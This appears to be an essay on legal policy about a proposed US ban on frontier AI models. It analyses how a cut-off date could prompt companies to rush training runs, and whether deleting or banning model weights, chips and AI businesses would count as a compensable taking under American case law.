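A large training run takes weeks or months. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 400 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the run would take about 67 days. At the same efficiency, a company with 100,000 of these chips could reach the American bill's threshold of 10^25 operations in about three days, and could complete a run 50 times the threshold in just under five months.

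A company that already had the chips could start and finish training a frontier model while a legislature debated a ban. It could move chips from research or serving customers to training, rent more from cloud companies, and start before its researchers had finished improving the design. It could also stop a run early or cut safety tests short. Cutting tests short would be the most worrying response, because the ban would then have led companies to release less carefully tested models.

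Companies would find it much harder to add computing capacity quickly. A large data centre usually takes more than a year to build, and a grid connection can take longer. Chipmakers often sell their output well ahead, and experienced staff are scarce. A rush lasting a few months would mostly use equipment that companies already had.

The green paradox probably applies only weakly to chips. A mine owner can leave coal in the ground and sell it next year, but a chip owner can't save unused computing time for later. Chip owners therefore already have good reason to keep their chips busy, and a coming ban would mainly change what they used them for.

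Besides training new models, a developer could rush to publish a model's weights before the deadline, knowing that no government could recall them, or copy the weights to a subsidiary abroad. Both are quick and cheap, and a limit on training would not prevent them.

There is no public evidence that any developer has rushed a model because of the 2026 bills, or said that it would. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced his plan, but OpenAI must have begun training it long before. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sanders's office, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, and reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if other companies and countries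 joined. But a company that expected its rivals to race to beat a cut-off date might feel it had to do the same.

AI companies have rushed to buy chips ahead of expected export controls. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four Chinese technology companies had ordered $5bn of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared the US would tighten its controls. Buying chips is easier than training a model, but the orders show that AI companies act on rules they expect.

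Companies would gain little by rushing to train models before either of the two 2026 bills took effect, since neither appears to exempt existing models. But Congress could add an exemption later to win votes, and some companies might rush in case it does.

### How to set a cut-off date without starting a rush

The simplest remedy is for the ban to take effect as soon as it becomes law. This removes the period between enactment and enforcement, when truck buyers rushed to buy, but companies could still rush during the months of debate beforehand. An immediate ban also gives honest companies no time to comply, so the legislature would need to allow a few days for any company halfway through a training run to stop safely.

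A cut-off date before enactment would also prevent companies from gaining by rushing to train models while the bill is debated. For example, the law could exempt only models that a company had finished training by the day the bill was published.

A backdated cut-off can seem unfair, because the company trained its model when doing so was legal and people should be able to rely on the law as it stands. The usual reply is that the company had public notice. If it starts a $4bn run after a bill with a clear cut-off date is published, it knows it may lose the money. Congress often backdates tax changes for this reason, and in *United States v. Carlton* (1994) the Supreme Court upheld one that reached back a little over a year, partly because the period was short.

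Notice is a good answer only if it is specific and the bill has a real chance of passing. Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills, and most fail. If every bill's date counted, a single senator could put an industry's investments at risk by filing a bill. Sanders announced his plan on 3 September 2026 but did not unveil the bill until 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A cut-off on the earlier date would bind companies to a text they couldn't yet read. A cut-off on the date a committee approves the bill would be fairer, but it would give companies more time to rush to train models.

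The US Constitution also limits backdating by barring Congress from punishing people for something that was legal when they did it. Congress could use a backdated cut-off to decide which models a company may keep using after the ban, but it could not make the earlier training a crime.

A government can also use a standstill order to freeze activity while the legislature debates a ban. In March 2019, six days after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand announced a ban on most semi-automatic weapons. It restricted sales by order the same afternoon so that people could not stock up before Parliament passed the law in April. Canada announced a freeze on handgun sales in May 2022 but did not bring it into force until October, and buyers rushed to gun shops in between.

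Both governments already had powers over gun sales. No statute clearly gives an American president similar power over AI training, and the order against Fable 5 relied on a contested reading of export law. A standstill would also impose costs even if the bill failed. If the example firm writes off its $20bn of chips evenly over five years, the chips cost about $333m a month. The firm would lose less than that if it used them for other work, but a standstill during a year of debate could still be expensive.

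Requiring companies to report training runs would be the least intrusive option. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senator Josh Hawley that has not become law, would go further by requiring developers to give the Department of Energy details of their training, and even their code and weights, on request. The minimum fine would be $1m a day, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills. The example firm's model has to earn about $7.3m a day to recover its training cost, so the minimum fine alone might not deter a company rushing to train before a ban.

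If companies had to report their training runs, officials could see a rush starting and would have a record of which models existed on the cut-off date, but reporting wouldn't stop the rush. The main drawback is that trade secrets could leak. If the law exempts runs already under way, companies could also abuse the record by registering runs they had barely begun. Exempting only finished models avoids this, provided the law defines "finished". Otherwise a company could rush through the expensive first stage of training before the deadline and do the rest afterwards.

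If a ban applied the same capability test to old and new models, it would need no cutoff date, and a company would gain nothing by finishing a dangerous model early. But the ban would then rely heavily on the tests, which can miss dangerous capabilities. Existing owners could also lose models that a date-based exemption would have protected.

Legislators can also make the exemption less valuable. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing in new standards so that buyers never face a sudden jump in cost. Because a ban is sudden by nature, legislators could instead limit how long the exemption lasts. If exempt status lasted one year and brought the example firm only $2bn instead of $10bn, spending $1bn to hurry would pay only if the firm thought the ban more likely than not.

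For a national AI ban, the best combination is probably a short exemption for models finished by the day a committee publishes a text likely to pass, and compulsory reporting that starts well before then. Companies could still rush to train models before that day. A promise of compensation could lengthen the rush if owners expected the government to pay for whatever they had built.

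## How would a US court decide whether a ban is a taking?

A court hearing a Fifth Amendment claim over a ban would first ask whether the owner had lost anything that counts as property. It would then check whether the ban fell under one of a few rules that automatically make a measure a taking. If none applied, the court would weigh the circumstances under the Penn Central test, under which owners usually lose.

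### Which AI assets count as property?

Chips, buildings and data centre leases are clearly property. But many developers rent their chips from cloud companies. In that case, the cloud company would claim for the chips, and the developer could base a claim only on its contract.

Contracts can be property too, but the government doesn't usually owe anything for making one useless. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. It lost the bargain when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output during the First World War. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it. The example firm would probably also lose a claim for the $30bn of computing it had agreed to buy and could no longer use.

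Model weights are harder to classify. Musser explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026) that they probably can't be copyrighted, because a mathematical process produces them and copyright requires a human author. Developers therefore rely on trade secret law, and trade secrets can be property under *Monsanto*. Weights that have been published are no longer secret, so developers of open models would have much less to claim for.

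Even against a closed developer, the government could argue that a ban on running a model takes nothing. A trade secret is mainly a right to stop other people from learning and using the information, and the ban leaves that right intact. The owner would correctly reply that a secret nobody may use is worthless, but a loss of value alone does not prove a taking.

Patents matter less. Musser notes that the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the Court of Federal Claims, held in 2006 that owners can't bring a constitutional claim when the government infringes a patent. In 2018 the Supreme Court called patents "public franchises" that the government can sometimes cancel, but said it was not deciding whether they are property under the Takings Clause. An AI ban might never raise the issue, because a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention but has never guaranteed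 that the owner may use it.

The last and largest item is the value of the business as a going concern. Courts distinguish between taking over a business and shutting it down. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes, and in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim compensation for lost customers as well as for the building and machines.

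*Huntleigh USA v. United States* (2008) is closer to an AI ban. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress made airport passenger screening a federal job, which ended the business of the private companies that had done it. Huntleigh sued, and the Federal Circuit ruled that Congress had frustrated its business without taking any of its property. Huntleigh could at least point out that the government had taken over its work, whereas nobody could lawfully do the example firm's work after an AI ban. Most of the firm's $150bn loss is profit that investors expected from a line of business, so *Huntleigh* is a serious obstacle to recovering it.

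### When the government takes the thing itself

The simplest automatic rule is that the government must pay when it physically appropriates property. A federal scheme to support raisin prices required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one season. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though the growers were entitled to a share of any profit the government made from the raisins. It also held that the government must pay for movable goods it appropriates, just as it must for land.

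Chief Justice John Roberts accepted in *Horne* that a limit on production might have cost the raisin growers just as much without being an automatic taking. This weakens AI companies' case, because a ban on training new models is a limit on production.

The Court extended the rule in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had given union organisers the right to enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year, and the Court held that even this part-time access was an automatic taking. It said the question is whether the government has taken property "for itself or someone else" or has only restricted what the owner may do with it. Inspections of a data centre would probably not trigger the rule, because the Court made exceptions for ordinary health and safety inspections and for access that the government reasonably requires in return for a licence.

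In June 2026, three months before his bill to ban superintelligence, Sanders put forward a plan that shows how much the answer depends on the government's method. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) describes it as a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The government would use its voting shares and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful.

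The law professor Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that Sanders's plan would plainly be a taking, because the government would end up holding stock that is private property. Somin concedes that a tax can be hard to distinguish from a taking, but thinks this plan is clearly a taking, partly because it aims to control the companies as well as raise revenue. If the government could avoid a takings claim by calling a seizure a tax, Somin argues, it could take anyone's house the same way.

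Shareholders in the example firm would lose $100bn under the stock plan and $150bn under a ban on frontier AI. But they would have a much stronger takings claim against the stock plan, because the government would have acquired something they owned.

### Is destroying weights the same as taking them?

If a law made the example firm hand its weights to a government department, the firm could rely directly on *Horne*. An order to delete the weights is harder to classify.

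The owner would argue that deletion is worse than what happened to the raisin growers, who might still have received a share of the proceeds. After deletion, the owner can't use, sell, study or store the weights. The government also doesn't have to gain anything for a taking to occur. In *Pumpelly v. Green Bay Company* (1871), a dam built under state authority flooded a farmer's land, and the Supreme Court treated the flooding as a taking although nobody had acquired the land.

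The government would answer that deleting the weights gives them to nobody, so it has not taken them "for itself or someone else". It could add that the firm keeps its drives and loses only the right to store a particular file on them. *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020) supports this side. Maryland had banned devices that make rifles fire faster, including devices people already owned, and a federal appeals court found no physical taking because owners did not have to turn the devices over to the state or anyone else. One of the three judges dissented on this point.

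The possession clause that Schlangen describes in S. 5493 resembles Maryland's law, since it would make keeping certain models a crime without requiring owners to hand them over. Under the Maryland reasoning, Congress could avoid the automatic rule by not demanding the weights. That seems a weak basis for deciding a claim worth billions, and the Supreme Court has not endorsed it. But lower courts have mostly been reluctant to treat bans on dangerous goods as appropriation, and a separate line of cases on harmful uses gives the government another defence.

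### The total-wipeout rule

The other automatic rule comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront plots in 1986, intending to build houses. Two years later, a South Carolina law to protect the coast banned building there, and a state court found that the plots had become worthless. The Supreme Court held that a regulation removing all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless the owner never had the right to use the land that way.

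Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion sharply distinguishes land from personal property (anything other than land and buildings). Because states have traditionally controlled commerce closely, he wrote, owners of personal property should know that new regulation might make it worthless. The Court repeated that distinction in *Horne*, although it gave both types equal protection against physical appropriation.

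However, Scalia added in brackets that the remark applied "at least" where the property's only productive use was to be sold or made for sale. Developers rarely sell the weights of their best models. They run the models on their own or rented servers and charge for the answers, which is more like operating a machine than selling stock. An owner could therefore argue that weights fall outside Scalia's remark. No court has adopted that argument for AI, and it would have to overcome lower courts' broader reading of *Lucas*.

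There is one shaky precedent for applying the rule to trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette ingredients public. Musser reports that the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought that publishing a secret wipes it out completely, as in *Lucas*. The other thought the wipeout rule covered only land, but found a taking under the Penn Central test.

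*Lucas* covers data centres more clearly than any other AI asset, because they are land and buildings. They are also the AI asset most likely to keep some value after a ban. Model weights could lose all their value, but *Lucas* probably does not cover them.

### The Penn Central test

Most claims over a ban would therefore be decided under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). Penn Central owned Grand Central Terminal and wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above it, which would have earned at least $3m a year in rent once finished. The city refused permission because the station was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court found no taking, partly because the company could still run the station as before and earn a reasonable return. The court named three factors for deciding such cases but did not say how much weight each should get.

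Economic impact is the easiest factor to put into numbers. A court compares what the property was worth with and without the rule, and owners need to show a very large drop. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), an owner said that zoning had cut its land's value from $10,000 an acre to $2,500, and lost. The Supreme Court has since cited this 75% loss to show that a severe fall in value is not enough on its own to establish a taking. The example firm's loss is also 75%. In *Walcek v. United States* (2001), the Court of Federal Claims said it had generally found regulatory takings only when the loss was well above 85%.

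Investment-backed expectations depend on what an owner could reasonably have counted on when it spent the money. A company that trained a model in 2023, when no bill in Congress would have banned it, is in a better position than one that ordered chips in December 2026. Buying property after a restriction becomes law weakens a claim but doesn't automatically defeat it, as the Supreme Court held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001).

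The character of the government's action is the vaguest factor, and Musser calls its meaning "often mysterious". It favours the owner when a measure resembles a physical invasion and, in some decisions, when a measure makes a few owners bear a burden for everyone's benefit. A frontier AI ban would apply to the whole country, but a handful of companies would bear most of the financial cost, which helps their case. The ban's aim of preventing harm helps the government.

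A court would not consider whether the ban was likely to work. In *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005), the Supreme Court removed that question from takings law because a rule's effectiveness does not show how heavily it burdens a property owner. AI companies therefore could not win compensation by proving that a ban would leave the public no safer, although they might raise the point in a different constitutional challenge.

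### The eagle feathers

The closest Supreme Court decision on goods that people already owned is *Andrus v. Allard* (1979). Traders had legally acquired Native American artefacts containing feathers from eagles and other protected birds, in some cases before the birds had any protection. Federal law banned all sales of the artefacts, regardless of when the birds had died. The U.S. Supreme Court (1979) upheld the ban without requiring compensation.

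The owners could still keep the artefacts, give them away or charge people to see them. Justice William Brennan reasoned that losing one of many property rights is not necessarily a taking, even if that right is the most profitable. He called lost future profits "a slender reed upon which to rest a takings claim". AI companies' largest losses from a ban would also be future profits.

*Allard* fits some bans better than others. If a law stopped a company from selling access to a model but let it use the model for its own research, the company would be in much the same position as the feather traders. If the company could only store the weights, it would have less left than the traders did, because nobody would pay to see them. A ban on possession would take away the right to keep the property, which is the right the decision most depends on. The Justice Department noted in a later case about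 eagle feathers that the law still lets people possess and transport feathers they obtained before the ban.

*Allard* has also lost some of its authority. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court found a taking when Congress stopped some Native Americans from leaving small shares of land to their heirs, although the law removed only one of the owners' many rights, as in *Allard*. Three justices wrote that the ruling effectively limited *Allard* to its facts. Three others, including Brennan, disagreed. The Court has never overruled *Allard*, and Scalia relied on it in *Lucas* when explaining why owners of personal property have less protection than landowners.

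### TikTok's claim

Two recent technology disputes are closer to AI. In April 2024, Congress required ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app by January 2025 or lose access to the American market. TikTok argued that a sale was impossible and that the law was therefore a taking that wiped out all the value of its property. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument in December 2024, along with TikTok's other constitutional claims.

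According to the passage quoted on the property law blog inversecondemnation, the D.C. Circuit judges thought the link between the law and TikTok's loss was weak, because ByteDance could spin off the whole business or sell the American part. China's export rules were a major obstacle to a sale, but the judges refused to let a foreign government create a takings claim by blocking one. In response to a separate argument that Congress had punished TikTok, the D.C. Circuit (2024) described the law as requiring "a sale, not a confiscation". The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 but considered only free speech, so it did not review the takings ruling.

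The ruling would help the government less in a case about frontier AI. ByteDance could sell TikTok to an American buyer who would run the same service. Under a general ban on frontier models, no American buyer could lawfully run the example firm's model, and a foreign sale might breach export controls. But the firm could still sell its chips, customer lists and tool AI business, so the government would have some basis for arguing that the loss was not total.

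The judges considered only the automatic rule, so they did not decide whether TikTok would have won under the Penn Central test. Some legal scholarship suggests that it would have lost under that test too, even if a court had looked only at the American business and found a 100% loss. On this view, a company's expectations matter more than the size of its loss, and a court should ask whether the government has pursued similar aims before and whether a company in that industry could have foreseen the method. American governments have restricted trade for security reasons since the country's early years, so a foreign-owned app had little reason to expect an exemption.

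Some case law supports this. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), American engineers lost their jobs with a Libyan oil company because of sanctions. The Federal Circuit found no taking, partly because relations with Libya were visibly deteriorating when the engineers signed their contracts.

The argument is less persuasive for an American developer selling to Americans. AI companies know that export controls may restrict their foreign business, but laws against building and owning a product at home are much rarer. A court would also have to avoid circular reasoning, because if every past regulation made the next one foreseeable, no company could ever claim that a new regulation upset its reasonable expectations.

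### xAI's challenge in California

The other dispute is over California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as its sources and whether it includes copyrighted work. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued in December 2025. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the company claims both an automatic and a regulatory taking, arguing that publication would destroy its trade secrets. The law applies to models released as far back as 2022. Sokhansanj thinks this could strengthen the claim, because xAI could not have known about the duty when it developed the earlier models.

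Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to suspend the law during the case. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle. But xAI had described what AI companies in general might keep secret, and had not shown that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries, apparently without revealing much, which also hurt xAI's case.

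xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. The lower court has paused its own proceedings, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a win for xAI would not settle whether California has taken its property.

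A company seeking compensation for banned weights could more easily identify its trade secret, since the weights are a particular file with a known owner and a record of what it cost to produce. But xAI's argument would not fully apply to a ban. Publication destroys a trade secret by letting competitors use it, whereas a ban leaves the information secret but stops everyone, including the owner, from using it.

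### The example firm's chips and weights

The example firm's chips cost $20bn and would resell for $8bn after a ban. They are certainly property, but the government would not be taking possession of them. The rule for a total loss of value would not apply either, even if it covered movable goods, because the chips would still be worth too much. Under the Penn Central test, the firm would want to present its loss as $12bn, or 60%.

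A court would probably find a smaller loss, because it should start from the chips' market price just before the ban, and chips lose value as newer ones appear. If that price had already fallen to $12bn, the ban would have cost the firm $4bn, a third of the chips' value. Owners have rarely won compensation for a loss of that size.

The result for the newest model's weights would depend on what the ban required.

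| What the law requires | Does an automatic rule apply? | The firm's position |
|---|---|---|
| Train no new frontier models, but keep selling this one | No | No loss on these weights, which may become more valuable |
| Stop running the model, but keep the weights | Probably not | A Penn Central claim, with *Allard* favouring the government |
| Delete the weights | Disputed | A strong claim if the court follows *Horne*, otherwise a Penn Central claim |
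| Hand the weights to the government | Yes, as physical appropriation | The strongest claim, unless the exception for harmful uses defeats it |

If the firm won, it would receive the weights' market value, which could differ widely from the $2.7bn in training costs still unrecovered six months after launch. A buyer might have paid far more if the model had a year of strong sales ahead, or far less if a competitor had just released a better one.

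Under the Penn Central test, the firm's claim would also depend on which property the court measures the loss against. A firm barred from ever running its model again has lost nearly 100% of the value of the model's weights. If the court instead compares that $2.7bn with the value of the whole $200bn company, the loss is about 1.4%.

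## Does it matter that other kinds of AI would stay legal?

A court measures an owner's loss against a body of property that lawyers call the denominator. If the denominator includes the example firm's tool AI business, the firm has kept $50bn. For a century, judges have disagreed about how to choose the denominator, mostly in cases about land.

### Coal that had to stay in the ground

The Pennsylvania Coal Company had sold the surface of some land but kept the right to mine all the coal beneath it, and the buyers had given up any claim for damage. In 1921 Pennsylvania banned mining that would make houses sink. The company won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Pennsylvania Coal Company v. Mahon* (1922). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that making it commercially impracticable to mine "certain coal" was almost the same as destroying it. He also wrote that a regulation becomes a taking if it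 "goes too far", which is the principle behind all regulatory takings claims.

Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He would have compared the value of the coal left in place with the value of the whole property, because owners should not gain rights against the public by dividing land into surface and subsoil. He pointed out that an owner could not defeat a limit on building heights by selling the space more than 100 feet up.

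Brandeis dissented, but later judges mostly adopted his method. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Murr v. Wisconsin* traces the change to *Penn Central*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat the air above Grand Central Terminal as a separate property.

*Keystone Bituminous Coal Association v. DeBenedictis* (1987) had nearly the same facts as the 1922 case. A newer Pennsylvania law required companies to leave some coal in place to hold up buildings. Across 13 mines, this came to 27 million of 1.46 billion tons, less than 2%. The companies argued that they had lost all of the 27 million tons. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this coal was not a separate property, and noted that the companies had not identified any mine that had become unprofitable.

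The companies also relied on Pennsylvania law, which unusually treats the right to support the surface as separate property that people can buy and sell. The majority dismissed this distinction as "legalistic", since the right was useful only to someone who also owned the coal or the surface. The value of model weights depends less on their owner's other property, because any company with enough chips could profit from a copy.

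Chief Justice William Rehnquist's dissent would help AI companies more. He thought the unmined coal was plainly a separate property and that its owners had lost every use of it. He also pointed out that in *Monsanto* the Court had treated the pesticide maker's trade secrets as the property, because state law defined them that way.

### Two lots on a river

In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), four siblings owned two adjoining lots, E and F, on the St. Croix River. They wanted to sell Lot E to pay for moving the cabin on Lot F, but local rules stopped them from selling or building on the lots separately because neither had an acre of buildable land.

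The government's appraiser valued the two lots at $771,000 if each could have its own house and $698,300 under the rules, a loss of about 9%. The siblings wanted the court to consider Lot E alone. Judging from the government's figures, Lot E was worth about $398,000 as a building plot, and the siblings' appraiser valued it at $40,000 without permission to build, a loss of about 90%.

The Supreme Court considered both lots together and found no taking. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the five-justice majority that courts should ask whether an owner would reasonably have expected the law to treat the holdings as one property. They should consider how state and local law divides the land, the land's physical features and surroundings, and whether the restricted part adds value to the rest. The siblings' lots were worth far more together than apart.

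Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices dissented. Roberts did not object to the result, but would have defined the property by its boundaries in state law in all but exceptional cases. He objected that Kennedy's test counts a regulation's reasonableness twice in the government's favour, once when the court defines the property and again when it decides whether there was a taking. Seifter (2017), in *Opinion analysis*, thinks it is unclear whether the dissent's approach would have led courts to find more takings. Three of the five justices in the majority have since left the Court.

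Kennedy wrote his test for land, so a court would have to adapt it to AI. State trade secret law would support treating each model's weights as separate property. The surroundings factor would matter more for recent models, whose owners knew that legislators were considering a ban. The effect on the owner's other property could hurt AI companies' claims most, because developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones, so a frontier model may be part of how a firm makes its tool AI.

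### How courts measure losses on goods and businesses

The Supreme Court has also applied the whole-property approach to a company's money. In *Concrete Pipe v. Construction Laborers Pension Trust* (1993), a company that left a shared pension scheme owed a sum equal to 46% of its shareholders' equity. The Court found no taking and refused to treat the money owed as separate property that the company had lost completely.

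Appeals over a federal AI ban would normally go to the Federal Circuit. In that court's *Rose Acre Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2009), an Indiana company sought compensation for rules against salmonella. For 25 months, the rules made it send many eggs from three farms to be pasteurised, which earned it about six cents a dozen less. The trial judge focused on the company's profit on the eggs, which had fallen by 219%, and awarded about $5.4m before interest and costs. The Federal Circuit reversed the award. It treated the eggs, rather than the business, as the property and found that they had lost only 10.6% of their value.

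The Federal Circuit preferred to measure lost value rather than lost profit because a percentage fall in profit depends heavily on the starting margin. If a product costs $3.00 to make and sells for $3.02, a rule that cuts the price by two cents removes all the profit but less than 1% of the value.

In *Of shoes and ships, eggs and farms*, the economist William Wade called the decision economically confused, saying the judges had mixed up eggs with farms and revenue with profit. The opinion gives him some support, since it describes the property in one place as all 135 million dozen eggs from the three farms and in another as only the eggs sent for pasteurising.

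An AI company could cite *Rose Acre* to argue that its model is the property, just as the eggs were in that case. However, the judges said owners generally can't recover lost profits or knock-on costs, such as cleaning henhouses. They did leave room for considering lost income when an asset earns money over time, which describes a model better than an egg.

Owners of apartments in a federal low-income housing programme had 40-year mortgages that they could pay off after 20 years, which would free them to charge market rents. Congress restricted that right in 1988 and 1990. In 2003 the Federal Circuit found a taking for four owners whose rate of return had fallen by about 96%. But in *Cienega Gardens v. United States* (2007), the same court set aside a later ruling in favour of other owners. It told the lower court to compare the loss with the value of the whole property, or with its income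 over its whole life, and to subtract any benefits the owners had received from the legislation.

In 2011 the Federal Circuit, bound by the 2007 decision to use the new method, reversed a finding that the government had taken another apartment owner's property. The loss under that method was about 18%, and the judges knew of no case in which a court had found a taking when the property lost less than half its value. Such disputes can last for decades. In *Anaheim Gardens, L.P. v. United States* (2020), the court revived five owners' claims over the same two laws, 30 years after Congress had passed the second.

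Courts have never set a fixed percentage for a taking.

| Year of decision | What the court measured | Loss | Taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Coal in 13 mines | Under 2% of the coal | No |
| 2017 | Two riverside lots | Under 10% | No |
| 2009 | Eggs | 10.6% | No |
| 2003 | Tanker barges | 13.1% | No |
| 2011 | Apartments | About 18% | No |
| 1999 | Land with limestone for mining | 73% | Yes |
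| 1926 | Land under new zoning rules | 75% | No |
| 1990 | Healthy breeding turkeys under quarantine | 77% | Yes |
| 1915 | A Los Angeles brickyard | 87.5% or 92.5% | No |
| 1994 | Wetland in New Jersey | 99% | Yes |

The Federal Circuit puts the brickyard's loss at 87.5%, but the values in the original case, $800,000 and $60,000, imply a loss of 92.5%. Owners whose losses fell between roughly 70% and 95% have won some cases and lost others, because the other Penn Central factors also matter. For instance, the turkeys were healthy, whereas the city considered the brickyard a nuisance to its neighbours.

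### The example firm's loss

If a ban left the example firm's newest model with no lawful use, the percentages would be as follows.

| Property measured | Before the ban | After the ban | Loss | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newest model's weights | $2.7bn of unrecovered cost | Nothing | 100% | The firm |
| The frontier business | $150bn | Nothing | 100% | The firm, if a court accepts that a business is property |
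| The chips | $20bn, at cost | $8bn | 60% | The government |
| The whole firm | $200bn | $50bn | 75% | The government, probably |

A smaller denominator makes the firm more likely to win but reduces the compensation it would receive. Compensation for the weights alone would probably be far less than the $150bn the firm's investors had lost.

The *Cienega* method could also lower the calculated loss on the model from 100%. If the model would have earned the same amount each month over an 18-month commercial life, and the firm had already sold access for six months, a court comparing lost income with lifetime income would find a loss of 67%.

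The 75% loss for the whole firm could also be higher or lower. Subtracting the $30bn compute contract and adding $8bn for the chips leaves $28bn, a loss of 86%. A court might exclude the contract as a knock-on cost. The government could argue that the ban had helped the firm's other products. If customers who lost their frontier models switched to tool AI, and that business grew from $50bn to $80bn, the firm's loss would be 60%. The government would need evidence for this. In *Rose Acre* it argued that the salmonella rules had helped the egg industry, but it had no figures, and the argument failed.

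### Does lawful tool AI rule out a total loss?

The government would argue that the firm can still sell tool AI to many of the same customers, using many of the same chips and engineers, just as the coal companies could still mine most of their coal. If the court considers the ban's effect on the whole firm, this argument defeats a claim that the ban wiped out the firm's property and weakens a claim under the Penn Central test.

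The legality of other kinds of AI is a much weaker answer to a takings claim if the court considers only the lost value of the banned model's weights, because a right to sell some other model doesn't give the banned one any use. But the weights would keep some value if the owner could lawfully remove their dangerous capabilities, or use them to train a small model for, say, reading medical scans. A ban on possession, which is how Schlangen reads S. 5493, would rule out both uses and so give owners a better claim.

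Lawful uses also preserve the chips' value only if somebody wants to buy or rent them for those uses. The example firm expects to sell its chips for $8bn, but if every frontier developer sold at once, the price might drop to $2bn. The firm would then lose 90% of what it paid for the chips, or 83% of their value just before the ban if that was $12bn. The government could reply that the firm should rent the chips out until prices recover, though the chips would age in the meantime.

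A data-centre owner with other customers would have a weak takings claim. Suppose its building was worth $10bn with a frontier developer as tenant and would be worth $7bn if rented to weather forecasters and tool AI companies. The loss is 30%, well below any that the Federal Circuit, in 2011, knew a court had found to be a taking. A remote site built for a single developer might lose much more.

Suppose a second firm has the same $150bn frontier business as the example firm but sells no tool AI. It could sell its chips for $8bn, so it would lose about 95% of its value. If courts measured each loss against the value of the whole company, the firm that had also invested in safer products would have the weaker claim, even though both lost the same frontier business. That seems a perverse result for a law meant to steer companies towards those products.

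### Could a company reorganise to make its loss total?

A developer could try to avoid the problem by putting its frontier weights in a subsidiary that owned nothing else. After a ban, the subsidiary would have lost all its property, and the parent would still hold the tool AI.

In *Murr*, Kennedy warned of "gamesmanship" by owners who redraw lot lines when they expect regulation. Roberts was less worried, but only because he thought courts could easily spot and disregard such changes. So all eight justices who took part expected courts to resist divisions of property made to support a takings claim.

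Courts look at how the owner treated the property. The Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Broadwater Farms Joint Venture v. United States* (1997) describes a developer that could not build on 12 of its 27 lots. The Federal Circuit counted all 27, because the developer had financed, bought and developed them together. But in *Lost Tree Village v. United States* (2013), the same court considered a plot of about five acres separately from the large community its owner had developed nearby, because the owner had left the plot out of its plans for decades. The owner eventually won compensation for a loss of more than 99% of the plot's value.

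It can also matter that properties have long been legally separate. The Murrs' parents owned one lot themselves and held the other through the family plumbing company. Wisconsin's exemption for existing lots protected undersized lots in separate ownership, so the Murrs' lots lost that protection once the children owned both.

A subsidiary set up years before anyone proposed a ban, with its own investors, accounts and customers, would therefore have a fair argument that its weights were a separate property. One created in December 2026, three months after Sanders introduced his bill, would have a weak argument, especially if the parent still paid for the training and ran the model. The court would also have to value the weights. If the parent was the subsidiary's only customer, the weights' apparent value would depend on a price the two companies had set themselves.

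## Do the companies' own warnings weaken their claims?

Frontier AI developers have an unusual problem with the expectations factor in the Penn Central test, because their own executives have warned for years that the technology could cause a catastrophe. The government could argue as follows:

1. Compensation protects only expectations that were reasonable when the owner invested.
2. Developers said publicly that their technology might be catastrophic and might have to be stopped.
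3. So they invested knowing that a ban was possible, and a ban would not upset any reasonable expectation.

The first premise is right for most claims over a ban, but not for claims under the automatic rules. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Horne* that people do not expect the government to take their property away, whatever they expect about regulation. So if a law made the example firm hand over its weights, the firm's past warnings would hardly matter. In *Palm Beach Isles v. United States* (2000), the Federal Circuit held that expectations are also irrelevant when a regulation removes all the value of land.

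### What the government had promised Monsanto

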